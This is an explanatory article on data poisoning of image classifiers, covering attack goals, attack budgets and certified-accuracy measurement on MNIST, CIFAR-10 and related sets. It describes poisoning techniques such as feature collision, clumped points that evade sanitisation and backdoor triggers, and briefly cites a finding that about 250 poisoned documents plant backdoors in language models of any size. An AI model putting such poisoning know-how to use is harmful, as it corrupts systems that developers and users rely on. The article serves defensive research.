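# Data poisoning of image classifiers: attack budgets and the measurement of certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

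## Poisoned training data, the image datasets and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or the name of an animal. A training algorithm compares the program's guesses on a large collection of correctly labeled pictures with their labels, and adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until the guesses mostly match. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set, a collection of pictures that were not used in training.

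All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the training examples. In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts, deletes or alters some of them so that the algorithm, while running as designed, produces a classifier with mistakes that suit the attacker. Each inserted, deleted or altered example is called a poisoned point. The attack budget is the limit on what the attacker may change, usually a number of poisoned points.

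Training data can be easy to tamper with because developers gather it from anonymous pages across the web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who post corrupted files and wait for scrapers to collect them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that extremists tagged photographs of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), still considers such attacks difficult to mount because they require some control over training. The cases it documents (a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware scanner) all involve systems that kept updating on new submissions. The datasets in this field are fixed collections, so researchers take a clean training set, poison it themselves and train again.

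### How a few examples move a boundary

The simplest model in this literature is the linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the products, and uses the sign of the total to choose between two classes. The prediction is sign(θ·x), where x is the image as a list of numbers and θ is the list of weights. The decision boundary is the set of points where the total is zero.

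A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to make the total hinge loss over the training examples small. With labels y = +1 and y = −1 and weights θ, the hinge loss of an example x is max(0, 1 − y θ·x). The loss is zero for an example well inside the correct side of the boundary. On the wrong side, it grows without limit as the example moves further away, which gives a distant poisoned point a lot of influence over the weights. A neural network stacks several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them, so its boundary can bend. Its last layer is usually a linear classifier that works on the features the earlier layers compute.

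A simpler, invented example shows how one poisoned image can move a classifier's boundary. Suppose a classifier tells handwritten 1s from 7s by the length of the top stroke in pixels. Its training rule averages the lengths in each class and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The clean 1s have strokes of 1, 2 and 3 pixels and the clean 7s have strokes of 7, 8 and 9, so the boundary is at 5. If an attacker adds one image with a 22-pixel stroke and the label "1", the average for the 1s rises from 2 to 7 and the boundary moves to 7.5. The classifier then mistakes the 7 with the shortest stroke for a 1.

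```
stroke length   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  ...  22
clean data      1  1  1     |     7  7  7
one insertion   1  1  1           7 |7  7  ...   1
```

A defender could throw out every stroke longer than 10 pixels. The attacker could then insert images with strokes of exactly 10 pixels, but would need four of them to make the classifier get the same 7 wrong. The filter makes the attack harder but still possible, though four insertions is a lot for a training set of six.

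Experiments on real digits show similar effects. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), fewer than 60 poisoned points almost doubled the error of a classifier trained on 1,000 images of all ten digits. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), with 800 training images and 20% poison, error rose from 3.7% to 39.1%. Neither result carries over to a classifier trained on 60,000 examples, because both training sets were tiny. The 2018 paper attributes the strength of its attack partly to having so few images for so many pixels.

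### What attackers want

Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by their goal. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error on ordinary test images until the classifier is useless. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few test images that the attacker has picked in advance, without affecting the rest. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label, and at test time the attacker adds the trigger to any image that should receive the label. Unlike the other two, a backdoor attack therefore requires access to the test image.

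Indiscriminate attacks usually show up in routine accuracy checks, as NIST notes, but a targeted attack can leave measured accuracy unchanged. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested targeted attacks on a pretrained network that told dogs from fish, with only the last layer trained on the new data. A single poisoned dog picture, made separately for each target fish, caused the intended mistake for all ten fish tested. Validation accuracy was 82% both before and after.

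One picture can do this because the last layer receives only features. Goldblum and colleagues describe feature collision, in which the attacker adjusts the pixels of a training image until its features nearly match those of the target, while a second term in the calculation keeps the pixels close to the original. A person checking the data sees a dog labeled "dog", but the classifier learns to assign that label to the part of feature space where the fish lies. Attacks that keep plausible labels like this are called clean-label attacks. In a label flip, the attacker instead changes the label and leaves the image unchanged.

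### The datasets

Four image collections come up again and again in work on certified defences.

| Dataset | Contents | Training images | Test images | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 0 to 9 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 784 pixels |
| MNIST 1/7 | the 1s and 7s from MNIST | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 50,000 | 10,000 | 3,072 pixel values |
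| Dogfish | dogs and fish | 1,800 | 600 | 2,048 features |

MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed digits from Census Bureau employees with digits from high-school students because the employees wrote much more neatly, and no writer contributed to both the training set and the test set. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so an evaluation that stops partway through the file will overstate accuracy. On the whole test set, the error rate is 12% for a plain linear classifier, 0.95% for the early neural network LeNet-5, and 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks.

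The two-digit subset is easier still, because a flat boundary separates 1s from 7s almost perfectly. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that an SVM trained on clean data misclassifies 0.7% of the MNIST 1/7 test set, or about 15 images, compared with 7.5% for all ten digits.

CIFAR-10 is harder to classify than MNIST. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each of the ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Krizhevsky, who created the set with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, reports 18% test error for an early convolutional network (a neural network that scans the image with small filters) and 11% when training also used altered copies of the images.

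Dogfish is a two-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Experimenters usually train the classifier on 2,048 features that a pretrained network, Inception-v3, extracts from each photograph, rather than on the pixels. The features slightly outnumber the training images, and Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore exploit overfitting, the tendency of an overly flexible model to fit peculiarities of its training set. An SVM trained on clean Dogfish data still misclassifies only 1.3% of the test images.

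These benchmarks are small and old, but researchers still use them. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) covers both MNIST 1/7 and Dogfish, and as recently as September 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on 8,000 MNIST training images. This is probably partly because every new attack or defence requires retraining, often many times, and training on small images takes less compute.

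### From surviving attacks to proof

Most defences against poisoning are empirical, meaning that the developer runs some published attacks and reports the defence as effective if accuracy holds up. A typical example is data sanitisation, where the defender discards training points that look anomalous and trains on the rest.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against a known list gives no assurance about the next one. Their objection is stronger than it may sound, because of the way attackers find their attacks. What an indiscriminate attacker would like to solve is a nested problem:

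maximise error(θ̂) over all permitted D_p, where θ̂ = argmin_θ loss(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

Here D_c is the clean training set, D_p is the set of inserted points, and θ̂ is the model the defender trains on both. Testing each candidate D_p requires retraining, and the problem is in general intractable. Even choosing the best labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Practical attacks are therefore approximate, so a failed attack alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the search was poor.

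Koh and colleagues showed that testing a defence only against existing attacks can be badly misleading. They took five sanitisation defences, each set to discard the most anomalous 5% of every class, and found that none of the existing attacks they tried got past any of them on any of the datasets. Then they designed three new attacks with those defences in mind. By adding 3% poisoned points, they raised the error of an SVM from 3% to 24% on a set of spam emails and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. One of their techniques is simply to place poisoned points in a tight clump. A detector that discards points far from their nearest neighbours will keep these points, because they are each other's neighbours. The effect on the image datasets was smaller. One of the new attacks raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and barely changed it on MNIST 1/7.

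Let B(D) be the set of all training sets that an attacker could produce from a clean training set D within a given budget. For a given training procedure, a certificate is a proof that some statement holds for every member of B(D), including those no one has thought to construct. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a certificate can give an upper bound. Steinhardt and colleagues studied an SVM on MNIST 1/7, with a defender who knows the true centre of each class and an attacker who adds up to 30% poison. They found no attack that caused more than 4% error and computed a certified bound of 7%. For Dogfish, the bound was 10%. Their proof holds only up to two approximations, one of which is that error on the training data is close to error on new data.

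The budget sets the reach of any such proof. If it covers label flips, it gives no protection against inserted images.

That 7% is a guarantee about average test error, and it has the form

error(f_D′) ≤ b for every D′ in B(D)

where f_D′ is the classifier trained on D′. On the 2,163 test images of MNIST 1/7, a bound of 7% leaves room for about 150 mistakes and gives no indication of where they will fall. Against an indiscriminate attacker that may be all one needs. Against a targeted attacker, who cares about one image, it is worth very little. The calculation also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack presumably lacks, and for that reason Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to assess defences at the design stage.

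The alternative is a guarantee about an individual prediction, a pointwise certificate. For one test image x it reads

f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every D′ in B(D)

This formula does not include the true label. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) stresses that the prediction is certain to stay the same but may still be wrong, in which case it would have been wrong without the attacker too. Rosenfeld's examples are loan and parole decisions, where the person affected wants to know that nobody tampered with the data to force the outcome.

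Many pointwise certificates rely on majority voting. The defender trains many classifiers, called base classifiers, on different parts or noisy versions of the training data, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. The larger that label's lead, the more votes an attacker has to change to overturn it. The proof uses the size of the lead to calculate a number of poisoned points that is guaranteed not to change the label.

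Pointwise certificates can be combined into a certified accuracy for a whole test set, which is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. No attack within the budget can push the actual accuracy below it. On MNIST 1/7, Rosenfeld reports that an undefended neural network does worse than random guessing once 4% of the training labels (about 520) have been flipped, while the certified classifier keeps an accuracy of at least 75%. The 75% holds whichever 520 labels are flipped, whereas the network's result comes from the particular flips the experimenters made.

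## Attack budgets: what it means to bound the number of poisoned training points

A certificate covers only the training sets in B(D), the collection of training sets that the attacker could have produced from the clean set D. Two certificates for "100 poisoned examples" can differ greatly in strength because researchers define B(D) differently. Some limit the number of poisoned images, some limit the number of changed labels, and some limit how far the pixels move.

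### Who moves when, and what the attacker knows

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sees n clean training examples, drawn at random from the data distribution, and chooses the poisoned points. The defender then trains on all the points without knowing which are poisoned, and tries to keep the test error low while the attacker tries to raise it. In a targeted attack, the attacker can also tailor the poisoned points to a chosen test image.

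The attacker in this game knows the whole clean training set and the defender's algorithm. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this assumption, which they concede may look generous, by arguing that secrecy is a poor basis for security and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, also assume perfect knowledge of the algorithm, and note that attackers in this literature typically have the training set and sometimes the test set. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, assume the attacker knows the network's architecture, starting parameters and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step) as well.

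A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because the proof covers every training set in B(D), including the one an all-knowing attacker would pick. Knowledge does matter in an actual attack, since a badly informed attacker will usually do less damage than the budget allows.

A certificate depends on what the attacker is assumed to be unable to change. Sosnin and colleagues assume that training reads the examples in the same order, starts from the same parameters and uses the same hyperparameters with or without the attack, and they note that their certificates are valid only under those assumptions. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do not need the assumption about order. They sort the images by pixel value before training and fix the random seeds, so an attacker gains nothing by shuffling the data.

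An attack budget can apply to each test image separately or to the whole test set at once. Rosenfeld and colleagues let the attacker build a new poisoned training set for each test image. With 10,000 test images and a budget of 100 points, that can mean 10,000 different sets of 100 points, although a real defender collects only one training set. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead bound how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change. Allowing a separate attack for each image gives an indiscriminate attacker too much power, but it is about right for a targeted attacker, because the defender does not know which image the attacker will target and wants the guarantee to hold for whichever one it is.

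### Counting insertions, deletions and modifications

The budget in Steinhardt and colleagues' game allows insertions only. The attacker adds a set P of poisoned points, so that

D′ = D ∪ P, with |P| = εn

where |P| is the number of points in P and ε is a fraction between 0 and 1. They leave out modification because many systems constantly take in new data from outside, such as product reviews, whereas changing a stored example would require breaking into the system first.

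The budget ε is a fraction of the clean set, not of the set the defender trains on. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST 1/7, the attacker adds about 3,900 images to the 13,007 clean ones, so 23% of the combined set is poisoned.

Levine and Feizi allow deletions as well. Their budget limits the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in exactly one of the two training sets:

|(D \ D′) ∪ (D′ \ D)| ≤ r

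Here D \ D′ contains the examples the attacker removed, and D′ \ D contains the examples the attacker added. Modifying an image counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds the altered version.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, count a modification as one. Their budget is the size of the larger training set minus the overlap:

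max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′| ≤ r

Suppose a training set has six images, and the attacker alters two of them and inserts one more. The poisoned set has seven images, four of which are unchanged originals. Jia and colleagues' formula gives 7 − 4 = 3, the number of changes the attacker made. The symmetric difference is 5, because it counts the two missing originals and the three new images.

If the attacker deletes *b* examples and inserts *a* new ones, then D′ has *n* + *a* − *b* examples, of which *n* − *b* are originals. The symmetric difference, which Levine and Feizi use, is *a* + *b*, while Jia and colleagues' measure is the larger of *a* and *b*. An attack of size *r* by Jia and colleagues' measure therefore has a symmetric difference between *r* (all insertions or all deletions) and 2*r* (all modifications). For example, an attack that modifies 100 images has size 100 by their measure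 and 200 by Levine and Feizi's.

A certificate for a symmetric difference of r thus covers r/2 modifications, rounded down. Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions or deletions, and therefore against four modifications. Conversely, a certificate for r = 100, as Jia and colleagues define r, covers every attack with a symmetric difference of up to 100, plus many larger attacks in which insertions and deletions balance.

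Whether to count a modification as one change or two is partly a convention, but modifications can also be harder to defend against than insertions or deletions. Jia and colleagues train each base classifier on a random subsample of the data, and derive separate formulas for attackers who only modify, only insert or only delete training points. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, subsamples of 100, and a test image whose winning label leads the runner-up by 50 percentage points of the vote, the formulas certify the prediction against 172 modifications, 243 insertions or 414 deletions. Neither way of counting a modification matches these figures exactly.

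Both ways of counting are symmetric, so if D′ is within r of D, then D is within r of D′. This helps a defender under attack, who has the poisoned set D′ but has never seen the clean set D. If the defender computes a pointwise certificate of r on D′, and the attacker made at most r changes, then D lies inside the certified region and the classifier would have given the same prediction without the attack. An insertion-only budget is not symmetric, because getting from the poisoned set back to the clean one takes deletions.

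### Label flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues restrict the attacker to the labels. The n images stay as they are, and the size of the attack is the number of positions at which the clean and poisoned labels differ:

r = the number of i for which yᵢ ≠ y′ᵢ

This fits a system whose inputs are trustworthy but whose labels come from the public. Their example is a spam filter that learns from users' reports, where an attacker can flag legitimate emails as spam. B(D) is much smaller here than in the cases above, but an attacker who flips exactly 100 labels in MNIST 1/7 still has about 10²⁵³ poisoned training sets to choose from, too many to check one at a time.

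One label flip has size 1 for both Rosenfeld and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, but a symmetric difference of 2. A certificate against arbitrary modifications also covers label flips, but the converse is not true. Restricting the attacker to label flips helps the defender a lot, because every base classifier can then learn from all the images as long as it sees only some of the labels. Levine and Feizi do this in a second version of their defence and certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 label flips, compared with nine insertions or deletions for the general version.

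Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their certificate can also be viewed as a defence against clean-label attacks. They reason that changing an image's features until they no longer fit the label is equivalent to changing the label until it no longer fits the features. This is a reasonable intuition, but the formal guarantee covers only changes to the labels, with the images held fixed. A training set with an altered image is therefore outside the B(D) that the guarantee covers.

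### Measuring how far the images move

An attacker who wants to escape notice may prefer to change many images slightly. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, use a budget for this kind of attack. They write δᵢ for the list of pixel changes to training image i, and measure its size by the ℓ2 distance ‖δᵢ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget is a single limit R on the whole training set:

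√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < R

The number of altered images has no separate limit. If r images each move by a distance d, the whole-set distance is d√r. A whole-set distance of 10 can therefore come from one image that moves by 10, 100 images that each move by 1, or 10,000 images that each move by 0.1. Weber and colleagues conclude that a defender who can assume fewer poisoned points can certify larger changes to each, in proportion to 1/√r.

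If each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), switching one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1 in this budget, and switching four is a distance of 2. Levine and Feizi, who are critical of this budget, note that the largest certificate reported for MNIST 1/7 was a distance of 2, which is equivalent to switching four of the 10.2 million pixels in the training set. Replacing an image can move it by up to √784 = 28 on MNIST and about 55 on CIFAR-10, so a certificate of 2 does not generally cover even one replaced image. The budget also doesn't include label flips, insertions or deletions.

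The kind of budget Weber and colleagues use suits an attacker who has to hide a faint pattern in existing pictures. A count of poisoned images cannot represent how faint the pattern is, because an image with one slightly brighter pixel counts the same as an image of something else entirely.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine the two ideas. Their budget has four separate limits:

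- at most r training examples differ from the originals;
- each altered training image moves by at most d_train;
- each altered label changes by at most d_label, where 0 means that the labels are fixed and 1 usually means that any label is allowed;
- the test image moves by at most d_test.

Several of the earlier budgets are special cases of this one. If the attacker can change labels but no images, the budget is Rosenfeld and colleagues' label flips. If the attacker can change the images and labels of r training examples without limit, but not the test image, the budget is Jia and colleagues' without insertions and deletions.

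Rose and Oprea's attacker can replace training examples but cannot insert or delete them, although Steinhardt and colleagues thought insertion was the only realistic move. Replacement makes more sense when the dataset's size is fixed in advance and the attacker supplies some of the entries, so that each poisoned image takes the place of a clean one. Sosnin and colleagues handle the difference by defining separate budgets for bounded changes, removal and replacement.

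Rose and Oprea use the same square-root rule to compare their certificates with those of Weber and colleagues. If r images each move by at most d_train, the whole-set distance is at most d_train·√r. Rose and Oprea also convert from other measures of change. If the budget limits the change to any one pixel, the ℓ2 distance can be up to √784 = 28 times that limit on MNIST and about 55 times on CIFAR-10. A limit of 0.1 per pixel therefore allows an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 on MNIST and 5.5 on CIFAR-10. The conversion is safe but loose, because the ℓ2 distance gets that large only if the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount.

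Limiting the change to each image helps only when the limit is tight. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea certify substantially more poisoned points with d_train = 1 than with no limit, but the advantage nearly disappears with d_train = 2. So if an attacker has even moderate freedom over the pixels, a budget that only counts poisoned points gives nearly as strong a guarantee as one that also limits the change to each image.

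These are the conversions for a few attacks on the same clean training set. "Outside" means that the budget does not allow the attack, so a certificate for that budget does not protect against it at any size.

| Attack | Symmetric difference | Larger set minus overlap | Number of label flips | Whole-set ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 insertions | 100 | 100 | outside | outside |
| 60 insertions and 40 deletions | 100 | 60 | outside | outside |
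| 100 labels flipped | 200 | 100 | 100 | outside |
| 100 images moved by 1 each | 200 | 100 | outside | 10 |

### When a certificate for training data covers backdoors

A backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the test image, whereas the budgets above, apart from Rose and Oprea's fourth limit, restrict only changes to the training set. A certificate for training data can still be of some use against backdoors, but it has to be a certificate for the image that actually arrives, with the trigger on it:

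f_D′(x + trigger) = f_D(x + trigger) for every D′ in B(D)

*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) uses the same formula for both kinds of attack, with a clean test image for ordinary poisoning and an image containing the trigger for a backdoor. The defender learns that the classifier would have made the same prediction for this image if the training set had not been poisoned.

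Even with this guarantee, the triggered image may receive a different label from the one it would have had without the trigger. If the trigger is a sticker that covers the whole digit, a classifier trained on clean data will not recognize the digit either. If the trigger is only a few pixels, the clean classifier will probably label the image correctly, and the guarantee is then nearly as strong as one would want.

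Weber and colleagues' guarantee has a similar form, but the training set used for comparison has the trigger patterns removed and keeps the labels that the attacker assigned. If the false labels alone are enough to cause a mistake, the two predictions agree and the guarantee holds even though both are wrong. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can still harm their classifier.

A certificate for the clean image x does not cover x + trigger, which is a different input and may get different votes. Researchers often compute certified accuracy on ordinary test images, so the figure is little evidence of robustness to backdoors. This is probably why Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, list Levine and Feizi's method as a defence against poisoning but not against backdoors.

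A stronger guarantee compares the triggered image with the untriggered one:

f_D′(x′) = f_D(x) for every D′ in B(D) and every x′ within d_test of x

Rose and Oprea certify that a prediction survives the poisoned points and the trigger together. In their calculation for noise added to the pixels, the trigger counts as one more altered image. If s poisoned images end up in a base classifier's subsample, the combined distance is √(s·d_train² + d_test²). With 100 poisoned images in the subsample, each at distance 1, adding a trigger at distance 1 increases the combined distance from 10 to √101, or about 10.05.

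*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) makes the same distinction between an attacker who modifies only the training set and one who can also modify test inputs. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) protects against backdoors by combining two existing methods. It trains networks on disjoint parts of the data, which limits how many networks the poison can affect, and then applies a standard technique for proving that a trained network's output stays the same under small changes to its input.

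Hammoudeh and Lowd count the features an attacker changes instead of the training examples. For a classifier that works directly on pixels, a trigger that occupies the same four pixels in every image is an attack of size four, whether the attacker plants it in ten training images or ten thousand. But replacing a single MNIST image can use up a budget of 784, one for each pixel, so neither kind of budget is stricter than the other in general.

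### A budget of time instead of points

All these budgets depend on the defender being able to put some limit on the number of poisoned points or the size of the changes. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, doubt that the number is limited in many practical settings. An attacker who posts images online can keep posting more and can open additional accounts.

They propose to limit time instead. Each example carries a birth date, meaning the date on which it became available for collection, and the attacker may insert and remove any number of examples but cannot set the dates directly. If t_first and t_last are the earliest and latest birth dates among the inserted and removed examples, and t_end is the date on which collection ends, then

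earliness = t_end − t_first + 1
duration = t_last − t_first + 1

Suppose a company collects images every month until June, and an attacker is active in March and April. The attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two. Both values are the same whether the attacker uploads forty images or forty thousand.

If an attack is short, a defender can train classifiers on data from different periods and let them vote, so that the attack affects only a few of the votes. Bounding an attack's duration does not bound the number of poisoned images, or vice versa. An attacker who inserts one poisoned image a year for ten years adds only ten images, but the attack lasts about ten years, whereas another attacker could insert a million images in one afternoon.

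This way of bounding the attack depends on trustworthy dates. Wang and Feizi assume only that no poisoned example can be dated outside the period in which the attacker is active. The attacker can still block someone's upload and submit the same content later. A collector without trustworthy dates from the source can use the day it first saw each example, but only for data it gathers over time. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are fixed collections without such dates, which is presumably one reason Wang and Feizi ran their experiments on news headlines.

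The 191,939 headlines span 71 months, averaging about 2,700 a month. An attacker with a budget of one month can replace an average month's headlines, 1.4% of the data, and add any number of new ones. Wang and Feizi note that defences based on a bound on the number of poisoned points may tolerate poisoning of no more than 0.1% of the data.

### Count or fraction

Papers state budgets both as counts and as fractions, and the choice can make the same attack look large or small. One hundred poisoned points are 0.17% of MNIST, 0.20% of CIFAR-10 and 0.77% of MNIST 1/7. A 1% budget is 600 points on MNIST, 500 on CIFAR-10 and 130 on MNIST 1/7. Jia and colleagues, for example, compare their result for 100 points on MNIST with other defences' results for 100 points on MNIST 1/7, where they make up more than four times as large a fraction of the training set.

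Some certificates are naturally stated as a count of poisoned examples, and others as a fraction of the training set. In Levine and Feizi's defence, each inserted or deleted example can change one vote, so for a given number of partitions and a given lead, the certificate is a count that does not depend on the training set size n. Jia and colleagues' certificate depends on how likely a random subsample is to contain poison, which depends on the poisoned fraction. With subsamples of 100 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the same formula certifies 172 modifications on MNIST but only 37 on MNIST 1/7, both close to 0.29% of the training set. The distinction is not absolute, since a defender with more data can also use more partitions.

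Whether a fraction or a count of poisoned points better describes a real attacker depends on how the attacker gains access to the training data. A fraction suits a contractor who labels one image in fifty, because the contractor controls 2% of the labels however large the dataset grows. A count suits an attacker who has to make and upload each poisoned image, since each one takes additional resources. A budget of 1% would allow this attacker ten images in a dataset of a thousand and ten million in a dataset of a billion, and it is hard to see why the attacker's resources should grow with the defender's dataset.

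It also depends on whether additional clean data dilutes the poison. In the invented example of stroke lengths, one image with a 22-pixel stroke moved the boundary between 1s and 7s from 5 to 7.5 because the classifier averaged over only three clean 1s. With thirty clean 1s of the same average length, the same image would move the boundary only to about 5.3. For a rule like that, the harm depends on the fraction of training images that are poisoned. Clean data does less to dilute a backdoor, because clean images do not contain the trigger and so adding more of them does little to weaken the classifier's learned response to it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in language models. In its experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor about equally well in models with 600 million and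 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

That evidence is about text, so the number 250 may not apply to images. Still, for backdoor attacks by outsiders, and perhaps for targeted attacks, it seems safer to describe the budget as a number of poisoned points than as a fraction of the dataset. A defender who promises to withstand a fixed fraction is assuming that the attacker needs more poisoned points as the dataset grows, which may not be true of these attacks.

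## Certified accuracy at each radius: definition, calculation and reading

A certificate for a test image gives its certified radius, the largest r for which the proof guarantees that no attack with r poisoned points changes the prediction. When base classifiers decide the prediction by majority vote, a clearly written 7 that nearly all of them recognise has a large radius, while a sloppy 7 that splits the vote has a small one.

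Jia and colleagues combine the radii of a test set of T images into the certified accuracy at r:

CA(r) = (1/T) · Σᵢ 1[f_D(xᵢ) = yᵢ] · 1[r*ᵢ ≥ r]

Here yᵢ is the true label of test image xᵢ, r*ᵢ is its certified radius, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An image adds to the total only if both statements are true, so a wrong prediction adds nothing, however large its radius.

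To calculate certified accuracy at radius r, the experimenter trains on the clean data without running an attack, computes the certified radius of every test image, and finds the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a radius of at least r. Chen and colleagues describe this as the common practice for certified defences. The same radii give the certified accuracy at every r, so the experimenter can plot the whole curve without further training.

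Certified accuracy never rises as r grows, because whether a prediction is correct does not depend on r, and the condition r*ᵢ ≥ r only gets harder to meet. An image that is not counted at r = 6 cannot be counted at r = 7, since an attacker who may change seven training points may also change only six.

CA(r) is also a lower bound on accuracy under attack. For any training set D′ that the attacker can produce with r poisoned points, every image counted in CA(r) keeps its original, correct prediction, so the classifier trained on D′ has an accuracy of at least CA(r). Its accuracy may well be higher, because the proof may fail to certify some images that the attack cannot change, a particular attack will usually leave some uncertified images correctly classified, and poisoned data can correct a mistake by accident. The bound applies to these T images and is only an estimate for new ones.

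### A ten-image test set

Suppose a test set has ten images. The classifier gets two of them wrong, and the other eight have radii 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 9, 9 and 12.

| Poisoned points r | Images that count | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80% |
| 1 to 2 | 7 | 70% |
| 3 to 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 to 9 | 3 | 30% |
| 10 to 12 | 1 | 10% |
| 13 or more | 0 | 0% |

At r = 0, the certified accuracy equals the clean accuracy, 80%. The image with radius 0 counts toward this figure but no longer counts once the attacker can poison one point. With five poisoned points, five of the ten predictions are guaranteed to stay correct. With ten, only one is.

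Papers often reduce the curve to a single number. Levine and Feizi report the median certified robustness, the largest attack size to which at least 50% of the test set is provably robust. In the example that is 5, whereas the textbook median is 3.5. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give misclassified images a radius of −1, so the ten radii in order are −1, −1, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 9, 9 and 12. The textbook median averages the two middle values, 2 and 5, while the 50% rule takes the upper one. With 10,000 test images the difference hardly matters.

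The median does not exist when clean accuracy is below 50%. Levine and Feizi therefore report "N/A" for a CIFAR-10 ensemble with 1,000 partitions and 44.5% clean accuracy, even though some of its predictions may have large radii. The median also does not describe the rest of the curve. If the three largest radii in the example were all 5 instead of 9, 9 and 12, the median would still be 5, but certified accuracy at r = 6 would be 0% instead of 30%.

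### What to check on a published curve

The left end of a curve can be lower than the clean accuracy if the method abstains on some images. Jia and colleagues estimate each label's share of the vote from a limited number of random subsamples, so their radii hold with 99.9% confidence. Their algorithm abstains when it cannot establish which label leads, and an abstention counts as an error at every r, including 0. If it abstained on the radius-0 image in the example, the curve would start at 70%. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid abstaining because they want to measure accuracy without an attack. When their bounds do not settle which label has the majority, their classifier returns a label anyway and certifies it against 0 flips. Comparing the two methods at r = 0 therefore puts Jia and colleagues' method at a disadvantage.

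The rule for breaking ties can change a radius by one. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 30 to 20 for a 3 over an 8. Five changed votes make the count 25 to 25. Levine and Feizi give a tie to the class with the smaller number, so the prediction is still 3 and the radius is 5. If the 8 had led 30 to 20, the radius would be 4. Jia and colleagues count every tie as a loss. The difference hardly matters on MNIST, where radii run into the hundreds, but it can visibly shift a curve on CIFAR-10, where the best median radius in Levine and Feizi's general defence is nine.

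The number of test images limits how finely two defences can be compared. Each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of certified accuracy on the full MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set and 0.17 points on the 600 test images of Dogfish. When a certified accuracy near 50% is used as an estimate for new images, its standard error is about 0.5 points with 10,000 test images, 1.1 points with the 2,163 of MNIST 1/7, and 2 points with 600.

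A certified accuracy above zero can also be worthless. A classifier that ignores its training data and always returns the same label has an infinite radius on every image. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot the certified accuracy of this constant classifier as a reference line, at about 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. On CIFAR-10, their own classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 label flips and stays above the 10% line up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the labels. Beyond that point, the constant classifier has the better guarantee. On a two-class dataset, a certificate stops being better than the constant classifier's at roughly the median radius, where certified accuracy falls to 50%.

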